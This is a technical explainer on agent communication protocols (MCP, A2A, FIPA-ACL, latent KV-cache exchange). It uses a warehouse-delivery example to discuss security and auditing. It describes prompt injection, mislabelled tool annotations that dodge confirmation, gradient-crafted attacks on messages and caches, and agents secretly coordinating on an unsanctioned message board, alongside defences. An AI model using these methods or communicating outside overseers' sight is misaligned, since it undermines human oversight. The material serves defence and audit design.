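Human approval helps only if the person can see what is wrong. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends asking for confirmation of sensitive operations and showing the user a tool's inputs before the call. A manager who sees only "Call get_quote?" will probably agree, but one who sees carrier B's price in a request to carrier C can stop it. Asking about every call would take a lot of the manager's time and encourage them to approve without reading, so the developers should ask only about bookings, gate access and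 calls that contain private data.

The developers can also separate data from commands by using two models. The first reads the carriers' text but has no tools or private data. It fills in a form with fixed fields, and an ordinary program checks the form. The second model has the tools and sees only this:

```json
{"carrier": "B", "price": 390, "currency": "EUR",
 "condition": "WRAPPED_BY_BUYER"}
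```

An injected sentence can still make the first model enter a wrong price, but the sentence never reaches the model that can act. This makes the system less flexible. If carrier B says "390, if the driver can use the north ramp" and the form has no code for that condition, a person has to handle the bid. The developers also have to define what `WRAPPED_BY_BUYER` means, which is the kind of work a FIPA ontology required.

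Schema checks make this separation effective. A field that must hold a number can't hold an instruction, but a free-text field can, so checking a result against its schema offers little protection if the schema allows any string. The check also can't detect a false price.

### Why tool annotations are only hints

An MCP server can attach four yes-or-no annotations to a tool:

| Annotation | What it claims | Assumed if missing |
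|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

A client could use these annotations to skip confirmation for `get_quote` and ask before `book_move`. But the server's developer writes the annotations, and MCP doesn't check them against the code. A malicious carrier could mark a booking tool as read-only so that the client won't ask. For this reason, MCP forbids clients to rely on annotations from an untrusted server.

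Even an accurate annotation describes only one tool, while the lethal trifecta depends on the agent's combination of tools. Annotations also don't help the model ignore injected text. When developers need a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the MCP project recommends network controls or a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can reach.

The host can still use annotations from a trusted server in the rules it enforces. For example, once the buyer's agent has read the rival bids, the host could block calls to any tool marked `openWorldHint` unless a person approves.

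### Bad signals and outvoted scouts

With a one-bit channel, an attacker who controls the scout can only lie. At worst, this has the same effect as pairing the truck with a scout that uses the opposite code.

A channel that carries vectors gives the attacker many more options. An attacker with a copy of the truck's network can search for the numbers that cause the worst action, using the same gradient calculation as training but with the goal reversed.

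The engineer can limit the damage by installing several scouts and having the truck follow the majority. Suppose each honest scout is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and each dishonest scout always reports the wrong dock:

| Scouts | No liars | One liar | Two liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | – |
| 3 | 97.2% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.8% | 72.9% |

The vote tolerates lying scouts as long as they are a minority. To tolerate two, the engineer needs at least five scouts, with five times the equipment and traffic of a single scout. If all the cameras face the same low sun, honest scouts will make the same mistakes, and the protection will be weaker than the table indicates.

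When messages are vectors, the truck can take the median of each number across senders, instead of the average that CommNet uses. If three honest senders report 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and an attacker reports 80, the average is about 20, but the median is 0.35. However, Brito and Baquero (2026) point out in *When Latent Agents Lie* that an honest agent may differ from the others because it saw something they didn't. If only one scout can see ice on the ramp, taking the median discards its warning.

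### Corrupted KV caches

Brito and Baquero studied a similar problem in latent communication. Several specialist agents each held part of the evidence needed to answer a question. Each sent a coordinator a short readable statement and its full KV cache. The attacker controlled one specialist and could alter the part of its cache that stored its wordless reasoning steps.

The table shows the share of 65 questions that the coordinator answered exactly right with the model Qwen3-4B. In the text version, the specialists sent only readable statements, and the attacker corrupted one of those instead:

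| Attack on one specialist | With caches | With text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 23.1% |
| It argues for a wrong answer | 23.1% | 32.3% |
| Random values replace its reasoning steps | 0% | 29.2% |
| The attacker multiplies them by eight | 0% | 30.8% |
| The attacker reverses their sign | 35.4% | 27.7% |

Two simple changes to one cache made every answer wrong, even though the readable statements could still look normal. On a larger set of 7,405 questions, both changes again reduced this model's score to zero. The random values did less damage to a larger model, Qwen3-8B, whose score fell from 52.3% to about 36%.

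The attacks on text were only rough equivalents of those on caches, because multiplying a sentence by eight has no exact meaning. Text also did better under every attack than without one, which suggests that the text attacks were weak or that 65 questions are too few to measure small effects. The results show that caches can fail in ways text can't, but they don't show that text is safe.

Checking the readable statements didn't help much, because the damage was in the caches. A check for unusually large values there caught both destructive attacks on all 65 questions, with no false alarms. When Brito and Baquero then gave the attacker access to the coordinator's gradients, it found changes of normal size that reduced the score from 32.3% to 7.7%, and the check caught none of them.

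Their stronger defence is a message authentication code that ties the cache to its sender, session and readable statement. In a replay of their experiments, the code accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The replay used stored descriptions of the caches, but separate tests on actual values also worked. When the coordinator dropped the rejected cache and used the rest, it answered 33.8% of the questions correctly. The code detects changes made after the specialist sends its cache, but it doesn't stop a dishonest specialist from signing a harmful one.

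*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) instead hides a pattern, called a *watermark*, in the cache's numbers. Beheshti and Xu report that their system verified all 1,500 handoffs on each of two Qwen3 models, with no significant loss of accuracy. A cache made without the right key scored close to zero.

It is less certain how well the system detects *altered* caches. Its basic rule flags a cache that scores below 0.01, while untouched caches scored about 0.31. In one attack, the altered caches reduced the agents' accuracy from 92.4% to zero but still scored 0.29, so this rule alone would have accepted them. Beheshti and Xu could locate the damage by comparing the scores of individual layers with those of clean caches, so an operator needs reliable reference values.

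Adding and checking the watermark also took time, about 0.38 seconds for a 14-token cache, and that time grows in proportion to the cache's length. At that rate, carrier B's 1,500-token cache would take about 40 seconds, far longer than the planner would probably need to write its findings as text. Beheshti and Xu expect faster code to reduce the time considerably. As with the authentication code, only the developers have evaluated the method.

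## Recording and reading what agents say to each other

Suppose pallet 17 arrives at 17:25, and the buyer refuses to pay the full 390 euros. Carrier B replies that its price depended on the buyer wrapping the pallet, and that its driver had to wait for this. An engineer who has to sort this out starts with the recorded messages and five questions:

1. Was there a message?
2. Who sent it, and to whom?
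3. What does it say?
4. What does it commit the sender to?
5. Why did the sender send it?

A channel's *inspectability* is how far an outsider can answer these questions from the recorded traffic. The later questions are usually harder. For example, the engineer may know that carrier B wrote "390 if the pallet is wrapped" without knowing who had to wrap it or why carrier B added the condition.

### What each channel leaves in the log

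The log entry below records carrier B's FIPA-ACL offer. The buyer's logging software adds the time, because an ACL message has no field for the time it was sent.

```
2026-10-07T14:42:10Z received
(propose :sender carrier-b :receiver (set buyer)
  :in-reply-to cfp-b :reply-with bid-b
  :protocol fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id buyer@warehouse-42
  :language fipa-sl :ontology haulage
  :content "((action carrier-b (move pallet17 1700))
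             (and (= (fee pallet17) 390) (wrapped pallet17)))")
```

The engineer also needs a copy of the `haulage` ontology as it stood that day. If somebody has since changed the definition of `fee`, the engineer could get the wrong answer about tax from the new version.

The scout's wire carries only a 0, so the engineer has to add everything else:

```json
{"time": "2026-10-07T16:48:03Z", "trip": 1001,
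 "scout": "scout-1, training run 14",
 "truck": "truck-7, training run 14",
 "camera_image": "docks-164803.png",
 "signal": 0, "truck_action": "left"}
```

The training run matters because another run could have produced the opposite code. With the image, the engineer can check what the scout saw.

In MCP, the buyer's host can record the tool call together with its result:

```json
{"time": "2026-10-07T14:41:55Z",
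 "peer": "carrier-b.example",
 "request": {"id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
   "params": {"name": "get_quote",
     "arguments": {"pallets": 1, "deadline": "17:00"}}},
 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
   "text": "390 euros if the pallet is wrapped. Quote q_7f3a."}]}}
```

If the buyer asks for bids over A2A instead, the entry could look like this:

```json
{"time": "2026-10-07T14:43:20Z",
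 "peer": "carrier-b.example",
 "taskId": "task-80", "contextId": "ctx-9",
 "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
 "message": {"messageId": "m-0", "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
   "parts": [{"text":
     "390 if the pallet is wrapped. Shall we book it?"}]}}
```

In the last two entries, the buyer's software adds the `peer` field after checking carrier B's certificate. A log that keeps only the JSON would be poor evidence of which company answered, because the proof of identity travels outside the message. For the same reason, carrier B should record which customer's credentials came with each request.

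Carrier B's planner and quoting agent may exchange a KV cache. Their log could name the two agents and the model, and include a hash of the cache. The engineer could later use the hash to check whether a stored copy matches the original, but couldn't read either the hash or the cache.

### The five questions compared

| | Was there a message? | Who sent it to whom? | What does it say? | What does it commit the sender to? | Why was it sent? |
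|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPA-ACL | Yes, if the platform keeps a log | The message gives names but no proof | Clear to anyone with the ontology | A proposal binds the sender under Contract Net | Unknown, because nobody can observe the sender's beliefs |
| Learned signal | Yes, if the engineer records the channel | The wiring or an added tag shows it | Clear only after tests on that pair of agents | Nothing | The engineer can test what changes the signal |
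| MCP | Yes, if the host or server keeps a log | The certificate and token show it | Readable, but open to interpretation | Depends on the companies' terms | Unknown for the other company's software |
| A2A | Yes, if either side keeps a log | The certificate and credentials show it | Readable, but open to interpretation | The state shows progress, and any promise is in the text | Unknown, because the agent is opaque |
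| Latent communication | Yes, if the operator records each handover | The operator's software shows it | Unreadable without further tests | Nothing | The operator can test what the cache changes |

Learned signals do better on the last question than on the third. The engineer owns both networks and can test whether the scout's signal depends on the lighting instead of the open dock. The buyer can't run such a test on carrier B's agent, even though it writes ordinary English.

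This advantage comes from owning the agent. Carrier B's engineers could rerun their own quoting agent with a different truck schedule and find out what made it ask for wrapping.

### Joining the entries

One entry rarely settles a dispute, so the engineer has to collect all the entries for the same job.

In FIPA-ACL, a search for `buyer@warehouse-42` finds the whole negotiation, and each `in-reply-to` links an answer to its question. If carrier B then negotiates with haulier D, that conversation gets its own identifier, and FIPA has no standard field to connect the two. The companies could add one, such as `X-parent-conversation`, but other agents could not interpret it.

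In MCP, an `id` identifies only one request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog requires a client to use a new `id` when it repeats a call after a broken connection, so the log may show two `book_move` requests that look unrelated until the engineer compares their `quote_id` values.

A *trace* is more general. It is a record of one job as it passes through several programs, and each step in it is a *span*. The program that starts the job creates an identifier for the trace, and the other programs pass it on. The web standards body W3C defined a format for this, called `traceparent`:

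```
00-7c1e5a90b2d34f6881aa03c95e2d7b14-3f9b62d108ac47e5-01
```

The four parts are the format's version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the span that made the call, and a set of flags. When a program calls the next one, it passes on the same trace identifier but replaces the span identifier with that of its own span. Monitoring software can then work out which step caused which.

MCP clients can put this value in a request's `_meta` field. SEP-414, a final proposal from the Model Context Protocol project, fixes three key names: `traceparent` for this value, `tracestate` for data used by particular monitoring products, and `baggage` for any other named values, such as the buyer's order number. MCP normally prefixes keys in `_meta` with a domain name, but the project made an exception because existing software already used the short names. Adding the prefix would break the link between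 the two sides' records.

Baggage could also help show who is behind a message. A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for the server-management system Kubernetes, uses it to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority to an agent. The buyer's log could then show which manager a booking was for. But the baggage doesn't prove that the identifier is correct, and if it travels with every call, the carriers receive it too. The buyer might prefer a random order number that only its own staff can link to a person.

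A2A groups messages by `taskId` and `contextId`. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, clients should not make up their own `contextId` unless they understand how the server will handle it, and an agent that can't accept one must reject the request. If the buyer asks three carriers for bids, it will therefore usually get three unrelated `contextId` values, and its software should save all three under its own order number.

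*Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, guidance that the A2A project wrote before version 1.0, also recommends sending trace context, but in HTTP headers. When the buyer sends carrier B a job over A2A and carrier B's agent calls a tool over MCP, carrier B's software therefore has to read `traceparent` from the header, create a new span, and put the updated value into `_meta`. If it skips these steps, the tool call appears as a separate job.

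### Where the trail breaks

Suppose carrier B does copy the identifier, and also hires haulier D. The complete trace would look like this:

```
buyer: get pallet 17 moved by 17:00
  get_quote to carrier A                      MCP
  get_quote to carrier B                      MCP
  SendMessage to carrier B, task-81           A2A
  ------------- the buyer's records end here -------------
    carrier B's agent: plan the move
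      assign_truck to the dispatch system     MCP
      SendMessage to haulier D, task-5        A2A
```

If the dispatch system answered "no truck before 16:30", that would explain the late arrival, but the buyer's log has only the states of `task-81`. A2A is designed to let carrier B keep its tools private, so the buyer can't expect to get the dispatch system's answer through the protocol.

The identifiers can change at this boundary too. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting systems, documents a broker that receives a task under one pair of task and context identifiers and passes it on under another. The broker stores the mapping between the two pairs, and the client never sees the second. If carrier B uses such a broker and deletes the mapping, even its own engineers will have trouble matching `task-81` to `task-5`.

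Trace context doesn't give the buyer the missing records. The software company aion publishes an A2A tracing extension in which clients send identifiers to servers, but servers should not return them in their answers. The operators are supposed to join the records in a shared monitoring system. The Model Context Protocol project presented its release candidate with a description of one trace that follows a call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. Such a trace is realistic inside one company, but the buyer and carrier B probably won't share a monitoring system.

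Ghumare reports that builders complain about this gap even when an agent reaches its MCP servers through a gateway, because developers set up monitoring separately for each layer. He advises recording spans under `taskId` and `contextId` from the start, before there are many agents to connect.

For two companies, a contract is more useful than a shared system. The buyer could require carrier B to keep its records for 90 days and to produce the ones with a given trace identifier in a dispute. Carrier B could then release the entries for pallet 17 without exposing its other customers, but it could still omit or change an embarrassing entry. If it sends the buyer a hash of its log when the job ends, the buyer can detect later changes, but not entries that were already false or missing.

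Operators often keep only a sample of traces to save storage, and a flag in `traceparent` indicates whether the caller may have recorded a given trace. Offers, acceptances and bookings should therefore go into a separate log that keeps every message.

### Required and optional records

The protocols require some identifiers, because the agents need them to communicate. They require much less for the benefit of someone who reads the log later:

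| Record | FIPA-ACL | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier for one message | Optional | Required for each request | Required |
| Identifier for the conversation | Optional | None | Required in the server's messages |
| Time | No field for when the sender sent the message | Included in tasks, not in ordinary calls | Optional, on a task's status |
| Trace context | No standard field | Optional, with a fixed format | Recommended in the project's guidance |
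| History of messages | Left to the platform | Left to the host and server | The server decides what to keep |
| Audit log | Left to the platform | Recommended | Recommended for sensitive operations |

Zheng and Zhang compared agent protocols and found none that requires a full audit trail, which they define as one that never has fewer records than messages. Software can check this easily, but passing is weak evidence of a good log, because a thousand records for a thousand messages would pass even if each contained only the word "message".

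They also list audit as unspecified in A2A, but the current specification does recommend audit trails for sensitive operations and logs of events such as failed logins. Carrier B can ignore both recommendations and still comply.

The buyer shouldn't rely on carrier B's copy of the conversation either, since carrier B's server determines what the task's history contains. The history may omit messages sent before the task began, which are the most likely to contain the price negotiation. The server may also delete finished tasks.

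The buyer's own log should therefore contain at least:

- each message exactly as the buyer sent or received it, with the time by the buyer's clock
- the identity that the buyer's software checked, separately from any name in the message
- the protocol's identifiers, the trace identifier and the buyer's order number
- the tool description or Agent Card in force at the time, or a hash of a saved copy
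- the version of the language model and the full text it received
- the name of any person who approved a booking

The full text matters because the host may shorten a carrier's reply before the model reads it. If the reply included "if the pallet is wrapped" but the model's input did not, the mistake was in the buyer's software.

A log this detailed is also a risk because it puts all the bids in one place. A2A forbids logging sensitive information, such as credentials and personal data, unless it is required and properly protected. The logging software should remove access tokens before it saves an entry, and the buyer should restrict who can read the rest.

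### Messages outside the protocol

Even with a perfect log of MCP and A2A traffic, investigators can answer the first question only for those channels. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in August. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, which a log of the agents' official protocol would not have captured.

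The warehouse's engineers should therefore also record which systems each agent connects to and which shared files it changes. They can compare this record with the protocol log and investigate any connection without a matching message. Blocking the connections an agent doesn't need is safer still, because a connection record shows that two agents could have communicated, but not necessarily what they said.

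### Readable and faithful messages

A message is readable if a person can understand it. It is *faithful* if it gives an accurate account of what the sender knows, intends or has done. Natural language makes messages readable, but a readable message can be unfaithful in several ways. Carrier B's agent might write any of these at 16:45:

| Message | What carrier B knows | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "The truck should be there around five." | The route planner predicts 17:25 | Vague |
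| "The truck has left the depot." | It left, but it has two other stops first | Incomplete |
| "The truck is stuck in traffic." | Carrier B sent it to a better-paying customer | False |

All three would look normal in the log. FIPA-ACL would make the third more precise but no more honest. By contrast, nobody can tell what the scout's 0 means without testing, but tests may show that the scout reports the open dock correctly 90% of the time. The buyer has no comparable figure for carrier B's explanations unless it checks them against other records.

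A message also may not reveal the reasoning behind it. Suppose the buyer's model picks carrier B and writes, "Carrier B is the cheapest." The model generated that sentence the same way it generates any other text, so B could be the cheapest and the model could still have chosen it for another reason, such as a tendency to pick the last carrier in its list.

The engineer can test this by rerunning the choice with the two prices swapped and everything else unchanged. The model's output varies, so one run isn't enough. If the model still picks carrier B in most of 20 runs, price did not determine the choice. If it switches to carrier A, the stated reason becomes more credible, though other factors may have contributed. The engineer should also change the order of the list.

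Reading more carefully won't solve the problem completely. Research has found that language-model agents can convey meaning that an observer of the text misses.

To check carrier B's messages, the buyer also needs evidence that carrier B doesn't control, such as the buyer's own gate and wrapping records. But the buyer can't tell even from those records whose job the wrapping was.

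## Choosing a means of communication for a given job

Developers choosing between these channels have a few direct measurements to start from, but most of the measured differences may come from the software or how the agents were organised rather than from the protocol.

### MCP and A2A on the same task

Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, built the same four-agent system once with MCP and once with A2A. It turned a description, such as one of a library that contains books and authors, into a formal model from which other software can generate code. One agent coordinated the work, one wrote the model, one checked its syntax, and one compared it with the description. The agents that wrote and compared the model used the language model qwen2.5-coder:32b. In the MCP version, each agent was a server with a single tool. The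 researchers kept the workflow fixed and validated both versions with 30 prompts.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Kinds of coordination feature used | 4 | 10 |
| Steps in one exchange between two agents | 2 | 6 |

The study is an experience report and doesn't compare success rates, delay or token use. It rates the protocols against seven requirements, and the ratings differ only on multi-turn conversations, where MCP fails the requirement. That rating is too harsh, since an MCP server can send a question during a call or a task, but MCP has no identifier for a whole conversation.

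Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration*, did measure delay and cost. The task was to answer 30 questions about open-source projects using four online data sources. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each question five times in each of three set-ups, which makes 450 runs, and all of them succeeded. The third set-up used keywords to send each question to either MCP or A2A. The table shows the averages for the other two:

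| Questions | Time, MCP | Time, A2A | Tokens, MCP | Tokens, A2A | Cost, MCP | Cost, A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 8.9 s | 19.8 s | 4,671 | 1,988 | 1.7 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Medium | 30.3 s | 36.0 s | 9,965 | 6,420 | 4.4 cents | 5.2 cents |
| Complex | 51.8 s | 45.1 s | 34,959 | 11,318 | 13.0 cents | 7.9 cents |

The MCP set-up had one agent, which collected every tool result in its own context. The A2A set-up had a coordinator and four specialists, each with a separate context. Dobrovolskyi attributes A2A's lower token use to these separate contexts, but the specialists could also have been MCP tools, like the agents Predoaia and colleagues built, and most of the reduction would probably have remained. The results therefore help decide when to split a job among several agents, but they are little help in choosing which protocol should connect them.

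### Protocol or implementation?

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared A2A with ANP, Agora and ACP, the IBM protocol that has since merged into A2A. It left out MCP because MCP connects agents to tools. The tests used the same model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B), prompts, workflow and hardware for every protocol and changed only the communication software.

In one test, a coordinator gave 1,000 questions to four workers. The mean time per question was 9.66 seconds with ACP, 9.70 with A2A, 11.36 with ANP and 13.14 with Agora. In a second test, teams of agents answered questions about documents, and the average number of successes ranged from 5.25 with ACP to 9.29 with A2A. In a third test, the researchers killed three of eight agents every two minutes. A2A kept 98.85% of its earlier rate of finding answers, compared with 81.29% for Agora, though that rate had been only about 15%.

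The message format explains very little of the delay. With four workers, encoding and decoding a message took 0.13 milliseconds with ACP and 4 milliseconds with Agora, but Agora's total delay was about 3.5 seconds longer. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra negotiation that Agora requires for each request. But they tested only one software kit per protocol, so a slow kit could also explain the result. They planned to compare several implementations but did not report doing so.

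The paper also describes retries in two incompatible ways. Each protocol kept its own retry behaviour according to the main text, but the appendix describes the researchers turning it off and handling recovery in a shared layer. This matters most in the test with killed agents, where retries help determine how many messages get through.

Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of a Hop*, show how large the effect of an implementation can be. They compared A2A with NLIP, an Ecma International standard for agents that communicate in natural language. Their agents took a transcribed question, used a language model to find relevant Reddit communities, and then searched them. The table shows the average time to pass a message to the search agent, with 19 questions asked five times each:

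| Software | Apple M1 | Apple M3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| NLIP | 7.2 ms | 7.6 ms |
| A2A, official kit | 69.1 ms | 31.5 ms |
| A2A, official kit with connection caching | 19.9 ms | 9.6 ms |
| A2A, Python-A2A kit | 30.8 ms | 35.2 ms |

The official A2A kit and Python-A2A implement the same protocol, but on the older M1 the official kit took more than twice as long. On the newer M3 Pro, it was slightly faster than Python-A2A. A developer who tested only the official kit on the M1 would conclude that NLIP is nearly ten times as fast as A2A, but with caching on the M3 Pro, that difference nearly disappears. Most of the official kit's delay came from setting up the connection. Sinha and colleagues attribute this setup time to starting the client and fetching the Agent Card.

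These delays also matter little once a language model is involved. On a third computer, the whole pipeline took between 778 and 859 milliseconds with all three default kits. The buyer would not notice an extra 60 milliseconds in a delivery that takes over an hour, but the delay might add up in a system that exchanges thousands of short messages. Developers of such a system should time the exact kit and settings they plan to use, especially since both this study and ProtocolBench used A2A kits from before version 1.0.

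### Can an agent simply be a tool?

Carrier B could wrap its whole haulage agent in one MCP tool called `move_pallet`. If that works, it may not need A2A at all.

The best argument for using MCP between agents is that many teams already use it and would avoid setting up and monitoring a second protocol. Microsoft's *Can You Build Agent2Agent Communication on MCP?* (2025) says this is possible, citing resumable streams, elicitation, sampling and notifications. MCP's July 2026 version weakened this case by removing resumable streams and deprecating sampling. But the Tasks extension now covers long jobs, and Predoaia and colleagues have built a system in which agents work together as MCP tools.

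The case for a separate protocol is strongest when the other agent may respond with a proposal of its own. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. A supplier's agent quotes a price and delivery time, and may suggest a substitute if the ingredient is out of stock. The restaurant can't easily define this exchange as a function in advance because it doesn't know what the supplier will suggest. Jones and Blount concede that a simple A2A skill could be an MCP tool instead.

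A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* draws the line by what is at the other end, and recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes MCP endpoints as deterministic services that don't reason. This rule is too simple, because an MCP tool can have a language model behind it. It is more useful to look at the job:

- Long tasks no longer settle the question, because both protocols can track them. A2A is more convenient if the partner should report progress through a webhook.
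- Several turns favour A2A when the answers are hard to predict or the conversation continues after one job ends. For one or two fixed questions, MCP's forms are enough.
- Separate owners favour A2A when the partner should decide how to do the work and may want to change the terms. A carrier that only sells quotes from a price list can use MCP, even with outside customers.

A team that owns all its agents and already uses MCP should start with MCP tools. A2A is worth the extra code once a partner needs to negotiate.

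### Does "deliver by 17:00" need a definition?

Whichever protocol they choose, the buyer and carrier B can read "deliver by 17:00" differently. The buyer may mean that the pallet has to be on the north dock by then, while carrier B may mean that its truck will be at the gate, still loaded. Both readings are natural, so the agents might not ask which one is meant.

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* argues that protocols should have agents agree explicitly on a shared vocabulary. In its design, one agent lists the vocabularies it supports, the other picks one, and both use that version throughout the conversation. The receiver's software then checks each message against it. If a traveller asks for a flight to "New York", the software finds that the vocabulary requires a single airport as the destination and sends a formal question about that field.

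*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* also tests the idea on general-knowledge questions and flight bookings. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet handled ambiguous requests correctly:

| Method | Questions | Bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without asking | 35% | 0% |
| Ask in plain language if the model chooses to | 44% | 67% |
| Check each field against a schema, then ask | 52% | 72% |

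Most of the improvement on bookings came from letting the model ask the user questions. When a further test removed the schema's list of possible meanings, accuracy on a smaller set of ambiguous questions fell from 51% to 35%, but accuracy on bookings stayed at 72%. Without a special vocabulary, a model can still detect that nobody named an airline, but it is less likely to detect that a complete question has two readings. These are single runs, and the simulated user always answered correctly, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

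Petrova and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the work of establishing meaning has shifted to the models. They are making a point about the history of the field, not replying directly to the layered design. NLIP applies a similar view by having agents describe their abilities in human-readable contracts, without negotiating over schema versions.

Both sides are partly right. The models can handle most of the buyer's conversation, but "deliver by 17:00" is a complete phrase with two readings, which is where the schema helped most. The companies should define the few terms that affect payment:

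```json
{"event": "unloaded_at_dock",
 "dock": "north",
 "latest": "2026-10-07T17:00:00Z"}
```

This is much less work than building a general ontology of haulage. A2A extensions already allow this for one domain at a time. For example, Jones and Blount describe the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which defines structured checkout data that agents can exchange in A2A messages.

### One agent and a stock database

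Suppose the buyer's agent needs to know how many empty pallets are in the warehouse. MCP is the best fit because the database offers a few fixed functions and has nothing to negotiate. The developers can run the server on the same machine, give it read-only access, and return the count as a number:

```json
{"item": "empty pallet", "count": 46, "location": "hall 2"}
```

Putting another agent in front of the database would only add a second model that could misread the question. In Dobrovolskyi's tests, simple questions took more than twice as long with A2A. If only one program will ever read the database, an ordinary function call is simpler than MCP. MCP becomes worthwhile when a second application needs the same data.

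Reading the stock records of 20 warehouses to answer one question could fill up a single agent's context. To avoid this, the developers could assign each region to a specialist agent that summarises that region's records. All the agents belong to one team, so the specialists can be MCP tools too.

### Two companies and a delivery

The buyer should use A2A for the move itself. Carrier B may need to ask about the pallet's weight, suggest a later time or turn the job down, and it doesn't want to reveal how it assigns trucks. The buyer can follow the task through a webhook and use its own gate scanner to confirm that the pallet has arrived.

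Most of the work happens inside the two companies, where MCP is more useful:

```
buyer's agent       -- MCP -->  warehouse stock system
buyer's agent       -- A2A -->  carrier B's agent
carrier B's agent   -- MCP -->  truck schedule
```

If the buyer also pays through its agent, the companies can add UCP for the checkout and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for proof that the buyer authorised the payment. Jones and Blount combine all four protocols in their restaurant example. Before the first job, the companies still have to agree on who may use subcontractors and what "delivered" means.

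### Robots on a narrow radio link

Suppose the scout and the truck share a radio link that carries only 50 bits per second. Even a short JSON-RPC request of about 90 bytes would take more than 14 seconds to send, without any HTTP headers. A compact message could look like this:

| Field | Size |
|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | 2 bytes |
| Counter | 2 bytes |
| Signal | 1 byte |
| Authentication tag | 8 bytes |

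These 13 bytes take about two seconds, most of it for protection against forgery and replay.

For two docks, writing down that 0 means left and 1 means right is easier than training a code, and any replacement scout can use the same table. A learned signal makes sense when nobody knows in advance what the scout should report, for example when it has to compress a camera image of a crowded yard into one byte. In that case, the engineer should train with realistic radio noise, test what the truck does with each signal, and keep the two trained networks together.

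The robots can still take part in the wider system through a gateway with a normal network connection. The gateway could receive the byte from the scout, look up its tested meaning and offer "left dock open" as an MCP resource, so the buyer's agent would never have to interpret the learned code. The gateway should also pass on the measured error rate, because "left dock open" can look certain even if the signal is wrong one time in ten.

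### A negotiation that an auditor can check

If all the carriers already run JADE, FIPA-ACL with Contract Net is a reasonable choice, because the performatives and the order of messages are ready to use. New partners are unlikely to have FIPA software, so the buyer will usually do better with A2A and a required extension that defines offers and acceptances. Carrier B's offer could then contain this structured part:

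```json
{"data": {
   "act": "propose",
   "offerId": "bid-b",
   "price": 390, "currency": "EUR", "tax": "excluded",
   "wrappedBy": "buyer",
   "event": "unloaded_at_dock",
   "latest": "2026-10-07T17:00:00Z",
   "validUntil": "2026-10-07T15:30:00Z"}}
```

A program can check that the buyer accepted `bid-b` before it expired and that nobody changed the price. The fields also specify who wraps the pallet, which a performative alone would not. The extension should state that an offer binds the sender until `validUntil`, and the companies' contract should confirm it.

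Carrier B should sign each offer, and the buyer should sign each acceptance. HTTPS shows the buyer that it is connected to carrier B, but an auditor who sees only the buyer's log can't tell whether the buyer edited the offer afterwards. If the offer is signed, the auditor can use carrier B's public key to check that it wasn't changed.

The agents can still add explanations in ordinary language alongside the fields. Carrier B might add, "We can wrap it for another 15 euros." If the buyer wants that, carrier B should send a new signed offer for 405 euros with `wrappedBy` set to `carrier`. The contract should state that the signed fields take priority over the accompanying text.
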